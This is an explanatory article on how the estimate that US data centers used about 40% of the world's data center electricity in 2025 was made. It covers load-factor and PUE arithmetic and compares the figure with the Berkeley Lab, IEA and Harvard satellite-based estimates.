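# The US share of global data center electricity use: the 40% estimate and how it was made

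## What the report found

The *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) estimates that data centers in the United States used about 313 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, nearly 40% of the roughly 788 TWh that data centers used worldwide. China was second, with about 206 TWh. The Energy Institute publishes this collection of energy statistics every year, and the 2026 edition, released on 30 June, was the first to include a table on data centers. A data center is a building or campus that houses servers and the cooling and electrical equipment that keeps them running. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and the kilowatt-hour is the unit on a household electricity bill.

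The Review started in 1952 as a six-page internal report on the oil industry for a few BP executives. The Energy Institute, a professional body for people who work in energy, took it over in 2023, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. The institute now produces it with the think tank Ember and the consulting firms Kearney and KPMG. The 2026 edition is the 75th.

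Data centers were a minor item at the launch. Nick Wayth, the Energy Institute's chief executive, told a press conference in late June that every form of energy had grown for the second year running, according to *Electrification and security* (Dalrymple, 2026) in the institute's magazine. The institute's press release, *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026), opens with five key findings, none of them about data centers. The 788 TWh and the 40% share appear further down, in the second half of a sentence about American electricity demand.

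The ranking became a headline in McCarthy's *Data centers use more power in the US*, the chart of the week at the clean-energy news site Canary Media, which was online by early July. McCarthy noted that 313 TWh is more than Australia, Italy, Spain or the United Kingdom generated in 2025. The Review's generation table confirms this, though Spain is close at 301.5 TWh. BOFIT's *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026), a July bulletin from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, included the US figure, and KPMG's *2026 statistical review of world energy* (2026) repeated the wording of the press release in August. A Harvard study of 403 American data centers, which Udinmwen (2026) covered for TechRadar in November in *So much for green AI*, is separate work and not the source of the 40% estimate.

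### What a data center uses electricity for

Servers use about 60% of a data center's electricity, storage systems and networking equipment about 5% each, and cooling 7% to 30% depending on how efficient the site is, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, a magazine summary of work by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The rest goes to uses such as lighting and to losses in the electrical equipment.

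Operators stack servers in racks, and the power a rack draws has started to vary widely. The most common design is still 4 to 5 kilowatts per rack, as it has been for more than a decade, but about one operator in seven now has some racks above 50 kilowatts. These figures come from the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which covered more than 800 owners and operators. Operators use the densest racks mainly for training AI models and other high-performance computing.

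Data centers also differ in who runs them. Many companies, such as banks, run their own, known as enterprise data centers. Others rent space for their own servers in a building run by a specialist firm (colocation), or rent computing from a cloud provider. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually run by or for a cloud or AI company such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. An AI-focused data center is built mainly to train or run AI models. The last two categories overlap a good deal, so adding the estimates for each would count some sites twice.

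The industry's standard measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no electricity went to cooling, lighting or losses. If servers, storage and networking take 70% of the total, as in the breakdown above, the PUE is 1 divided by 0.7, or about 1.43. The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced the measure in 2007. The average in Uptime's surveys fell from 2.50 that year to 1.65 by 2014, as operators found cheap fixes such as letting the supply air run warmer. It has fallen more slowly since, to 1.52 in 2026.

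The 1.52 average counts every facility equally, regardless of size. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports that the average drops to 1.36 when each site is weighted by its size. The choice of average matters when estimating a country's total consumption. If the computers draw 100 megawatts, the facility draws 152 megawatts at the first average and 136 at the second, a gap of about 12%. The weighted figure seems the better choice for a national total, since large sites account for more of the electricity. Neither figure measures whether the computers do useful work, so a hall full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE.

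### Power is not energy

All of the numbers are amounts of electricity used over a year, although Canary Media uses "power" in its headline and "power demand" in its subheading, and the Energy Institute titles its table "Data centre power demand". The difference matters because most news about data centers gives figures in units of power.

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity. For large data centers it is usually given in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a constant draw of one gigawatt for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). (The Review's methodology mistakenly describes this unit as "terawatts per hour"; it is terawatts multiplied by hours.) Dividing annual energy use in TWh by 8.76 gives an average draw in 2025 of about 90 GW for the world's data centers and about 36 GW for American ones.

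When a company announces a one-gigawatt campus, the gigawatt refers to capacity, the most power the site can or may draw. Actual draw is lower because some halls are still empty, servers sit idle part of the time, and operators keep a margin for hot days and equipment failures. Average draw divided by capacity is the load factor. A one-gigawatt campus with a load factor of 60% uses about 5.3 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh at full capacity. Multiplying the total announced gigawatts by 8.76 therefore overestimates annual use in TWh, perhaps by a lot. The Review's figures for 2025 depend on how S&P Global, which supplied them, converted capacity to use.

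### Six years of figures

The table below goes back to 2020 and gives amounts in TWh. The last row is the US figure divided by the world figure.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 410.8 | 453.7 | 494.4 | 578.4 | 658.2 | 787.8 |
| United States | 172.8 | 186.3 | 206.0 | 232.5 | 249.0 | 312.6 |
| China | 86.9 | 94.4 | 103.0 | 131.7 | 171.0 | 205.7 |
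| Europe | 84.5 | 99.5 | 103.3 | 109.7 | 131.0 | 144.6 |
| US share | 42% | 41% | 42% | 40% | 38% | 40% |

World data center electricity use nearly doubled in five years. In 2025 China accounted for about 26% of it and Europe for about 18%. Europe here includes the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine as well as the European Union. The figure for China covers only the mainland, and the US figure excludes territories such as Puerto Rico.

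What the headline leaves out is the pace. American data centers used 25.5% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, against 19.7% more for the world as a whole. The US added 63.6 TWh out of a worldwide increase of 129.6, so about half of the growth in 2025 happened in one country. China added 34.7 TWh and Europe 13.6. (The institute normally corrects growth rates for the extra day in leap years such as 2024. The rates in this table match the uncorrected division; with the correction they would be about 25.9% and 20.0%.)

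The US share fell from 42% in 2020 to 38% in 2024, then partly recovered to 40% in 2025, so the longer series does not show the US pulling away. The pattern in 2024 was nearly the reverse of that in 2025. American use grew by only 7% and Chinese use by 30%, and China accounted for half of the world's increase. Over the five years, the US contributed 37% of the growth and China 32%. American data centers used twice as much electricity as Chinese ones in 2020 and one and a half times as much in 2025.

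The figure for the rest of North America (Canada and Mexico) falls from 18.4 TWh in 2023 to 5.5 TWh in 2024, and the notes don't explain why. A real drop of 70% in one year is implausible while the industry is growing quickly. The figure for the Middle East and Africa more than doubles, from 9.0 TWh in 2022 to 21.7 TWh in 2023. The most likely cause of both changes is that sites were added to the underlying database, dropped from it or reassigned to another region.

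If the missing 13 TWh or so was dropped from the database, the world total is slightly too low and the true US share in 2025 is about 39%. If S&P Global instead moved those sites into the US row, the share on the old basis is about 38%. Neither error is close to large enough to change the ranking. But both are about as large as the yearly changes in the share, so a claim that the US share "rose two points" deserves less confidence than a claim that it is around 40%.

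### Next to the rest of the world's electricity

Data centers used about 2.4% of the 32,202 TWh of electricity the world generated in 2025. In the US, they used 313 TWh, or 6.6% of national generation (BOFIT rounds this to 7%). The share was 3.7% in Europe and 1.9% in China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the US. As shares of consumption, these percentages would be slightly higher, because the gross generation figures include electricity that power plants use themselves and that is lost in power lines.

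Data centers account for a larger share of the growth in electricity use than of the total. Evans and Nam calculated that they made up 15% of the worldwide increase in 2025, or 130 TWh of a raw 855 TWh. Correcting both numbers for the leap year gives 14%. Evans and Nam added that electrification of industry, heating and transport is a far larger driver of demand worldwide. In the US, however, data centers used an extra 64 TWh, which is nearly half the size of the 133 TWh increase in generation.

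### An estimate, not a meter reading

No global body meters data centers. Utilities know how much electricity they deliver to each site, but they generally treat this as the customer's private information, and national statistics usually count data centers within a broader category of commercial buildings. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an analysis of the twenty largest operators, found that only thirteen publish fleet-wide figures for both PUE and water use. The European Union partly fills this gap with a reporting scheme for data centers, which has no global equivalent. eu-LISA, the EU agency for large IT systems, presents PUE values for 2024 from that scheme.

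The Energy Institute got its data center table from a commercial supplier, S&P Global Energy, whose analysts at 451 Research keep a database of individual sites. The analysts use a bottom-up model, which adds up the electricity each facility is likely to use. They take the computing power in use, apply an average PUE to allow for cooling, lighting and security systems, and then assume how much of the time the sites run, depending on the type of owner. The Review publishes neither the assumptions nor a margin of error. A figure such as 787.8 TWh therefore looks much more exact than it can be, and rounding it to about 800 TWh would be reasonable.

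The table's "world" total covers only 47 countries. The table has no row for Russia and its neighbors, which have their own rows in the Review's other electricity tables. The analysts also leave out server rooms and closets inside ordinary offices, very small "micro" data centers and telecom hubs. Cryptocurrency mining does not appear in the notes, so readers cannot tell whether the total includes it.

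Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, put worldwide data center consumption in 2025 at 447 TWh, a little over half of the Review's figure for the same year. The gap is too wide to be explained by rounding or a few missing countries, so the two firms must be counting different things or making very different assumptions about how heavily the equipment is used. The growth estimates are closer. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* estimates growth of 17% in 2025, compared with 19.7% in the Review.

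The US and world figures used to calculate the American share have to come from the same model. Dividing the Review's 313 TWh for the US by Gartner's 447 TWh for the world gives 70%, which is not a meaningful estimate of that share.

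## How capacity is turned into annual electricity use

The Review's figure of 313 TWh for the United States is based on 451 Research's database of data centers. The database covers more than 13,000 facilities in 130 countries, according to the product page for S&P Global's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base*. A newer S&P Global page gives a count of more than 14,500. For each site, analysts record who owns it, how much power it can take and how much of that power it uses, and they update the figures every quarter. Converting these figures to terawatt-hours takes a short calculation that depends on one large assumption.

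### The calculation

1. List the data centers in a country.
2. Record the capacity of each one.
3. Assume a load factor for each one.
4. Multiply capacity by load factor and by 8,760, the number of hours in a year.
5. Add up the results for the country.

With capacity in gigawatts, the formula is:

annual electricity use (TWh) = capacity (GW) × load factor × 8,760 ÷ 1,000

The energy researcher Tyler Norris points out that a regulator can't work out a new 500-megawatt data center's annual consumption without knowing its load factor. The site would use 2.4 TWh a year at 55% and 3.9 TWh at 90%.

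S&P Global's version also multiplies by PUE, because its analysts start from the computers' power use. Capacity figures can cover either the computers alone or the whole building, and sources don't always specify which. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a study of 472 American sites, leaves PUE out of its electricity calculation because its capacity figures already cover the whole facility. Multiplying by the industry's average PUE of 1.52 would have inflated the result by 52%.

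Since S&P Global's assumptions are not public, anyone who wants to know the load factor behind the American figure has to work backward.

### Working backward from 313 TWh

US data centers drew about 64.4 GW from the grid in 2025, up 25% in a year, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). If they had drawn that much all year, they would have used 564 TWh. The Review's figure for their electricity use is 312.6 TWh, or 55% of that. The 55% is calculated from these two published figures, and S&P Global may have used a different percentage.

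One reason to doubt this load factor is that the 64.4 GW is capacity at the end of the year, while the 313 TWh is electricity used over all twelve months. A data hall that opened in November adds its full capacity to the first figure but very little to the second. A 25% rise implies about 51.5 GW at the end of 2024, so the average over 2025 was roughly 58 GW. At full load all year, 58 GW would use 508 TWh, which makes the load factor 62%.

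The 64.4 GW figure makes sense only as something close to the most power that the sites can take. "Grid power supplied" could describe an average draw, but an average of 64.4 GW would add up to 564 TWh over a year. That would be about 12% of all the electricity generated in the US in 2025, and far more than S&P Global's own estimates of annual use.

A more serious problem is that the gigawatt series covers hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining data centers but leaves out enterprise data centers other than those of the big technology companies. S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025* (2025) explained this exclusion for an earlier edition. The firm's terawatt-hour figures typically do include enterprise sites, according to Grama (2025), writing for S&P Global. Crypto mining seems to be in both the numerator and the denominator, since the Review's figures include it,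 according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

The 2020 figures suggest that the mismatch is real. S&P Global says capacity has nearly tripled since 2020, which puts the 2020 figure at perhaps 22 or 23 GW. The Review's figure for US consumption rose by only 81% over the same period, from 172.8 to 313 TWh. The same calculation as before gives a load factor of 86% to 90% for 2020, which is hard to believe for an industry then known for half-used buildings. More likely, the 173 TWh included many enterprise sites whose capacity was missing from the 22 or 23 GW. If some of that mismatch remains, the 55% for 2025 is too high for the sites in the capacity series. For illustration only, if enterprise sites used 40 of the 313 TWh, the rest would be running at about 48% of capacity.

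Between 2024 and 2025, capacity rose 25% and consumption 25.5%, so the implied load factor was 55% at the end of both years. A model that multiplied new capacity by an unchanged load factor would therefore produce about the same growth as the Review's US figure shows. That growth is good evidence that companies built a lot of data centers in 2025, but much weaker evidence on whether the existing ones got busier.

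### How much the load factor matters

Each percentage point of load factor changes annual electricity use by 5.6 TWh when capacity is 64.4 GW. The table shows the US total at three load factors, first with year-end capacity and then with the average capacity for the year.

| Load factor | 64.4 GW (end of 2025) | 58 GW (average over 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 254 TWh | 229 TWh |
| 55% | 310 TWh | 279 TWh |
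| 70% | 395 TWh | 356 TWh |

For the same buildings, moving from 45% to 70% adds 141 TWh in the first column, almost as much electricity as the Review gives for all data centers in Europe.

S&P Global's own publications give different figures for US consumption. Its *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* has a base forecast of 366 TWh for 2025, 17% more than the Review. That forecast and the firm's September 2025 capacity forecast of 61.8 GW together imply a load factor of 68%. By the following spring, S&P Global had raised its capacity figure to 64.4 GW, yet the Review's consumption figure was lower than the forecast.

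North America accounts for 67 of the 72 TWh by which the world total shrank. In November 2025, Grama gave 451 Research's forecasts for that year as 145 TWh in Europe, 267 TWh in the Asia-Pacific region, 386 TWh in North America and 860 TWh worldwide. The Review's figures for Europe and Asia-Pacific are within 1% of these, but its figure for North America is only 319 TWh. A general change to the model, such as a lower PUE everywhere, would have changed the other regions' figures too. The analysts therefore changed how they treated North America, either in the load factor or in the set of sites. They may have treated crypto mining differently, although that would be hard to reconcile with Our World in Data's account.

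The same forecasts make it look even less likely that the odd fall in the Review's figure for Canada and Mexico, from 18.4 TWh in 2023 to 6.2 TWh in 2025, reflects a real collapse in demand. Subtracting 366 from 386 leaves 20 TWh for the two countries, which is close to the 2023 figure and far above the 2025 one. The subtraction is rough, because the 386 comes from Grama's low-end scenario and the 366 from a base forecast.

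### What load factors are in practice

Published load factors for data centers run from about 50% to 96%, partly because the term is defined in different ways. Utilities usually divide a site's average draw by its highest actual draw instead of its capacity, as a memo on the website of the data center company CloudHQ does. In an example from Norris, a site's peak is 80% of its capacity and its average draw is 90% of that peak. A utility would report a load factor of 90%, but the site used 72% of its capacity, a ratio Norris calls the capacity utilization rate. Claims that data centers run at 90% can therefore be correct by the utility definition and still give the wrong answer in the formula above.

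Some load factors are probably too high in either sense. Utility forecasts imply a 96% load factor for new data centers, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*. John Wilson of the consulting firm Grid Strategies called this unrealistic because even AI sites have to stop for maintenance.

*Powering the Future of AI* (2026), a study of Europe's energy transition, provides the most direct evidence, using hourly records from real sites. In a group of 57 British data centers with high-voltage connections, the load factor stayed above 67%. For hyperscale sites in Texas, it stayed above 52% and varied more over the day and the year. These are minimums, so the averages were higher. If the study measured load against each site's peak rather than its capacity, the share of capacity used would be lower than these figures suggest.

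*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites simulations of AI training by Newkirk and colleagues in which average power use is 62.1% of the equipment's rated power, or 75.1% of the highest power measured. The paper itself uses 70% for a scenario in which AI sites run harder than ordinary hyperscale ones. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute analysts expect 50% to 80% for very large sites, depending on how much of the floor holds working equipment and how hard that equipment runs.

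Given this evidence, a load factor of 55% is somewhat low for data centers that are full and busy, but reasonable for a national fleet that grew by a quarter in a year. A load factor of 62% is well within the range. The published evidence is not strong enough to support a figure above 80% for the whole country.

### Why sites draw less than their capacity

Some of the gap between capacity and electricity use arises because servers rarely draw their rated power, which is the most they could draw and the level engineers size the wiring for. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, that servers training AI models run at 80% of their computing capability, and that servers answering users' requests will run at only 20% in 2030. If power rises in a straight line from idle to full load, a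 training server draws 84% of its rated power and a server answering requests draws 36%. Norris gives a higher figure for servers answering requests, 40% to 60% of their computing capability.

Training also stops often. Norris cites Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 graphics chips, where the job was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by faulty hardware. All the chips have to work in step, so one failure can idle the rest.

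When a company asks a utility for a connection, the capacity it requests covers the computers, the cooling and what Smith and colleagues call design margins. An analyst therefore can't apply the servers' usage rate to the capacity of the whole site. Doing so overstates the load by about 9 to 18 percentage points, according to the modeling cited in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. On 64.4 GW, that mistake would add between 51 and 102 TWh to the annual US total.

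Some capacity also goes unused because the space has not been filled yet. An operator may secure power for a whole campus and install the servers over several years. Corporate tenants used to lease more than they needed because they expected to grow into it, and Bisnow, a property news site, reported that data centers with such tenants typically used only about half of their available power. Dean Nelson, who chairs the industry group Infrastructure Masons, told Bisnow that at least 40% of the capacity built worldwide is never used. Nelson was campaigning against the waste at the time, so his figure is better treated as an informed claim than as a measurement.

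AI companies demand more power, and some industry insiders told Bisnow that usage was rising. But AI has also created a new reason for capacity to sit idle. Dan Thompson, an analyst at 451 Research, gave the example of a company that builds one megawatt of equipment for an AI application. If the application never becomes popular, the data center and the utility must still keep that megawatt available in case demand suddenly arrives.

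### A gigawatt figure that is already an average

The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates that American data centers used 256 TWh, about 6% of the country's electricity. This is equivalent to an average power of 29.2 GW. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026), published by the energy news service E&E News, reports the estimate.

The 29.2 GW figure is an average draw, since multiplying it by 8.76 gives 256 TWh with no discount for idle capacity. It is therefore comparable to the 35.7 GW average draw behind the Review's figure, not to S&P Global's 64.4 GW of capacity. The Review's average draw is 22% higher, which is a real disagreement but much smaller than the more than twofold gap between 29.2 GW and 64.4 GW.

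Applying a load factor to the 29.2 GW would discount idle capacity twice. At 55%, the result would be 141 TWh, which is too low according to the Authority's own account. For any source that gives both figures, if the gigawatt figure times 8.76 equals the annual terawatt-hour figure, the gigawatt figure is average draw.

If both organizations counted the same sites, 256 TWh from 64.4 GW would mean a load factor of 45%, the lowest row of the table above. That assumption is doubtful, since the Authority may well have left out sites that S&P Global includes. But if it held, a ten-point difference in load factor would be enough to explain the whole gap between the two estimates.

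### Where the method breaks

Counting announced projects at full capacity is the easiest way to greatly overestimate electricity use. Companies proposed about 181 GW of very large data centers worldwide in 2025, according to the Uptime Institute. Running at full power all year, they would use 1,587 TWh, twice the Review's total for every data center in the world. The institute expects half of such projects to go ahead and half of those to reach their planned size, which leaves a quarter of the proposed capacity. At the institute's load factors of 50% to 80%, that quarter would use between 198 and 317 TWh a year.

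Requests to utilities are not much more reliable. In Ohio, regulators ordered large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, whether they use it or not. S&P Global reported that requests to the local utility then fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. The Review avoids most of this problem because its table is based on installed capacity. But for buildings that have power and few servers, its estimate still depends on how quickly the analysts assume the buildings will fill up.

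Facilities missing from the list, by contrast, make the total too low. Revisions to 451 Research's figures give some idea of how large this error is. In July 2025, Hering and Dlin (2025) reported the firm's estimate for the US at the end of 2024 as 47.4 GW. The growth rate published in May 2026 implies about 51.5 GW for the same date, roughly 9% more, even though 2024 was already over when the firm made the first estimate. Better information about known sites may explain some of the change, and newly found sites the rest. The descriptions of the database do not mention enterprise data centers, so any enterprise consumption in the Review probably comes from a separate estimate.

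Using a single load factor for every country would add further error, because usage differs from place to place, as the British and Texan records suggest. The mix of facilities also varies within the US. Crypto mining made up most of the demand in Texas, according to Hering and Dlin, while Virginia had more leased space than any other state. S&P Global varies its assumptions by type of owner. Its *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026) gives capacity in March 2026 as 62.2 GW in the US and 34.0 GW in China. Combined with the Review's consumption figures for 2025, those capacities imply load factors of 57% for the US and 69% for China.

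The 12-point gap between the countries may exist because Chinese data centers really use more of their capacity, or because the 34.0 GW leaves out Chinese sites whose electricity is in the Review. The American capacity figure for March, 62.2 GW, is also lower than the 64.4 GW from three months earlier, even though the industry was growing fast. Those two figures must measure slightly different things, which is another reason to be cautious about the gap.

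### Which errors cancel in the US share

A percentage share is sturdier than the total it comes from, but only against errors that affect every country alike. Let U be the Review's figure for the US (312.6 TWh) and R its figure for everyone else (475.2 TWh). If the true values are a times U and b times R, the true share is:

US share = aU ÷ (aU + bR)

If the estimates for the US and the rest of the world are wrong by the same proportion, the US share stays at 39.7%, however large the error is. For example, if S&P Global's load factors are 20% too high everywhere, the world total is also 20% too high, but the share doesn't change. The share also stays the same if the average PUE is too high by the same proportion in every country, or if the estimates leave out a type of site that makes up the same fraction of consumption in the US as elsewhere.

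An error in only one country's figures changes the US share. If the rest of the world is held at 475 TWh, a load factor of 45% on the 64.4 GW of US capacity gives a share of 35%, and a load factor of 70% gives 45%. Near the published figure, a 10% error in the US total changes the share by a little over two percentage points. The forecasts from late 2025 would put the US share at about 43% (366 of 860 TWh).

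If American sites had run at the 69% implied for Chinese ones, the US would have used 376 TWh and its global share would have been 44%. If Chinese sites had instead run at the American 57%, China's total would have dropped to 171 TWh and the US share would have risen to about 42%.

The PUE assumption could instead make the US share too high, because large sites have less overhead and the US has many of them. If the model applied the simple average of 1.52 to every country but the right figure for American sites was 1.36, correcting it would lower the US total to 280 TWh and the share to 37%. Counting announced projects as if they existed would also raise the US share, because North America has 80% of the capacity proposed in 2025. Unlisted sites inflate the share of whichever country has fewer of them, and nobody outside S&P Global can check which country that is.

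The ranking is less sensitive to errors than the share is. US data center electricity use would fall to the Review's figure for China only if US data centers drew, on average, less than 37% of the 64.4 GW, well below the 50% at the low end of the Uptime Institute's range.

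## Other ways to measure US data centers

The best test of the Review's 313 TWh is to compare it with estimates made by other methods. Most of those for 2025 are lower. Three other estimates for the whole US industry fall between 224 and 247 TWh, and a study of 403 very large sites estimated 82 TWh for a slightly earlier period.

### Counting the equipment

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory start from the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. They estimate the national total from how many of those servers are still running and how much electricity each one uses, so they don't need to know where the data centers are. In a June 2026 report funded by the US Department of Energy, Smith and colleagues at the lab estimated that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity consumption.

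The first step is to work out how many servers are in use:

servers in use = servers in use last year + this year's shipments − this year's retirements

The researchers assume that servers retire after a fixed service life, so the number retired each year equals the number shipped several years earlier. They use five years for servers with AI chips and 5.7 years for recent ordinary servers. The AI chips are either graphics chips, such as Nvidia's, or custom chips that companies like Google and Amazon design for their own use. By this method, the US had 30.9 million servers in 2024, 4.2 million of them with AI chips. In 2018 it had 16.3 million, nearly all ordinary.

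Most of the shipment numbers come from the market research firm IDC, and the estimates of chips per server come from another firm, Omdia. The chip count matters because a server with eight graphics chips draws several times as much power as one with two.

The next step is to estimate how much power a server draws on average. For an ordinary server the formula is:

average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

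Utilization is the share of a server's computing capability in use, averaged over the year. A server that draws at most 500 watts, idles at 30% of that (150 watts) and has a utilization of 20% draws an average of 150 + 0.2 × 350, or 220 watts. It therefore uses 44% of its maximum power to do a fifth of the work it could do. For AI servers, the researchers average working power and idle power, weighted by the time the server spends in each state.

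The researchers calculate servers' annual electricity use by multiplying their average power by the number of servers and the 8,760 hours in a year. They do the same for storage and networking equipment, then multiply by PUE to include cooling and other overhead. They get PUE from simulations of cooling systems instead of operators' reports. Their simulated PUE for AI facilities in 2024 is 1.145, and their average for all American data centers is 1.45. An average server with custom AI chips drew about 950 watts that year, or 8,300 kilowatt-hours over the full year and 9,500 with overhead.

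The report estimates that electricity use grew 14% from 2023 to 2024 and 22% from 2024 to 2025, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023 and 234 TWh for 2025. The 2025 figure is partly a forecast, because the shipment data ended with the third quarter. An earlier Berkeley Lab report, from December 2024, estimated that American use rose from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption. The new figure for 2023 is about 8 TWh lower, mainly because analysts cut their counts of graphics chips shipped and the researchers lowered their assumptions about how hard some AI servers run.

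The weakest part of the model is its assumption about how heavily those servers are used. In the 2024 report, the researchers assumed 40% utilization for AI servers that answer users' requests. Industry experts then told them the real rate was much lower, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many of them nearly idle at other times. The new report instead uses the rates of ordinary company-owned data centers, which rise from 10% in 2014 to 20% in 2030. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measurements to confirm this.

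Idle power is also disputed. The model assumes that idle servers draw 20% of their rated power, which measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support. Some industry experts suggested the figure could be as high as 50% in commercial AI data centers, where operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster. Raising both idle power and utilization from 20% to 30% for servers answering requests adds about a fifth to the model's 2030 forecast. The effect on the 2024 estimate should be smaller, since AI servers were a much smaller part of the fleet then.

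The shipment counts are estimates too. Analysts often calculate them by dividing a chipmaker's revenue by an assumed average price. For custom AI chips, IDC has only a world total, and the researchers assign all of it to the US even though Google rents out its own chips in places such as the Netherlands and Taiwan. That assumption probably has little effect on the 2024 estimate. Shipments that year included about 1.9 million custom chips, enough for about 315,000 servers with six chips each. At 950 watts each, those servers would use about 3 TWh a year, including overhead, so if a third of them were abroad, the US total would be only 1 TWh lower.

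The formula for servers in use could also make the total slightly too high. As written, it counts a server that left the factory in December as if it had run since January, and it includes servers in storage that are waiting for a building with power.

Other forecasters' historical figures are closer to the lab's than to the Review's. Smith and colleagues compared estimates from the Electric Power Research Institute, Goldman Sachs, Boston Consulting Group and others, and found broad agreement on 150 to 200 TWh for 2023, compared with 232.5 TWh in the Review. However, the lab's work isn't wholly independent of the Review, because S&P Global supplied some of its input data.

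### The same model for the whole world

The IEA uses Berkeley Lab's approach to estimate data center electricity use worldwide. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* estimates the total at 485 TWh in 2025, up from 416 TWh in 2024. The US portion is 224 TWh in 2025, up from 183 TWh in 2024 and 154 TWh in 2023.

The agency also uses IDC's data on server shipments, which it checks against data from Omdia, SemiAnalysis and the Borderstep Institute in Germany. It estimates storage from shipments of hard disks, and networking equipment from the number of ports on the servers. It then divides the servers, storage and networking equipment among hyperscale, colocation and enterprise data centers, each with its own utilization and PUE. In 2025, hyperscale sites used 200 TWh worldwide, colocation sites and similar service providers used 170 TWh, and enterprise sites used 115 TWh.

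The agency's average PUE for 2025 is 1.13 for hyperscale sites and 1.89 for enterprise sites, so running the same server takes about two-thirds more electricity at an enterprise site. The analysts also adjust PUE for climate. They estimate that US computing equipment used 173 TWh and that the average US PUE was 1.30. Multiplying the two gives the 224 TWh, allowing for rounding.

The IEA's main difficulty is determining which country the equipment ended up in. It relies mostly on IDC's breakdown of sales by region. To split regions into countries, it adds data on market revenue, databases of data center projects, and a 2016 World Bank index of each economy's adoption of digital technology. It also applies US estimates of server lifetimes and utilization to the rest of the world. The US share could therefore be wrong even if the world total is right. Each 10 TWh that the agency wrongly counts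 inside or outside the US changes the US share by about two percentage points.

As published, that share is 46% in 2025, compared with 40% in the Review. The two sources also disagree about 2024. In the Review, US data center electricity use grew by only 7% that year and the US share fell. The IEA's figures imply that US use grew by 19% and that the US share rose from 43% in 2023 to 44%. Smith and colleagues estimate growth of 14%. The higher estimates suggest that the dip in the Review's series came from its database or assumptions and wasn't a real slowdown.

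The IEA and Berkeley Lab totals are within about 5% of each other in both 2024 and 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the IEA used the lab's model, many of its assumptions and its main supplier of shipment data. If American servers draw much more power when idle than the lab assumes, for example, both totals are too low.

### Checking sites against satellite images

In a study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, a Harvard-led team compiled a list of 403 hyperscale data centers in the US and estimated how much electricity each one used from May 2024 through April 2025. Their central estimate for all 403 is 82 TWh.

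The researchers first had to compile a list of American hyperscale sites. No public, authoritative list exists, and operators rarely publish where their sites are or how much power they draw, according to *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* by Dominici (2026), a Harvard professor who co-wrote the study. The Newsweek article *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) says the researchers identified the sites from satellite images. The study's June preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, gives a slightly different account, in which the team combined records from several sources, including private data providers, and used the images to check that each site was real and looked like a hyperscale data center.

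The researchers included only sites run by large cloud or internet companies, or by colocation firms serving such companies. They also required each site to have a capacity in the tens of megawatts and buildings with the size and layout typical of hyperscale sites. They set no minimum floor area, because new AI buildings can use far more power in the same space. They left out cryptocurrency mining.

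The average site had a capacity of 39.9 megawatts, so all 403 together had about 16.1 GW. An image of a roof doesn't show how busy the servers under it are, and the researchers had no meter readings. They therefore ran four scenarios with different load factors:

| Load factor | Electricity use, May 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|
| 48% | 68 TWh |
| 58% (central) | 82 TWh |
| 66.3% | 93 TWh |
| 70% | 99 TWh |

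The study uses 58% as the central value because it fits models of how power flows through a data center and a separate check based on PUE. The arithmetic is the same as for S&P Global's estimate, but the study adds a list checked site by site, code that anyone can inspect, and a stated range for the load factor.

A February draft of *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) put the sites' share of American electricity at 2.10% or more. The published version puts it at 1.8%, with a range of 1.5% to 2.2%. The range matters because the estimate changed while the number of sites stayed the same. The 66.3% load factor would give about the February share, so a change in that assumption may explain most of the revision.

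The 1.8% also depends on the figure used for total US electricity use. It implies a total of about 4,500 TWh, higher than the roughly 4,100 TWh used for Berkeley Lab's 4.7% for 2024. With the lab's total, the 82 TWh would be 2.0% of US electricity use.

Of the 403 sites, 142 were in Virginia and used about 21 TWh, a quarter of the total. Sites in Oregon used 11 TWh, those in Ohio 9 and those in Iowa 7. The four states together accounted for more than half.

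### Where the sites' electricity comes from

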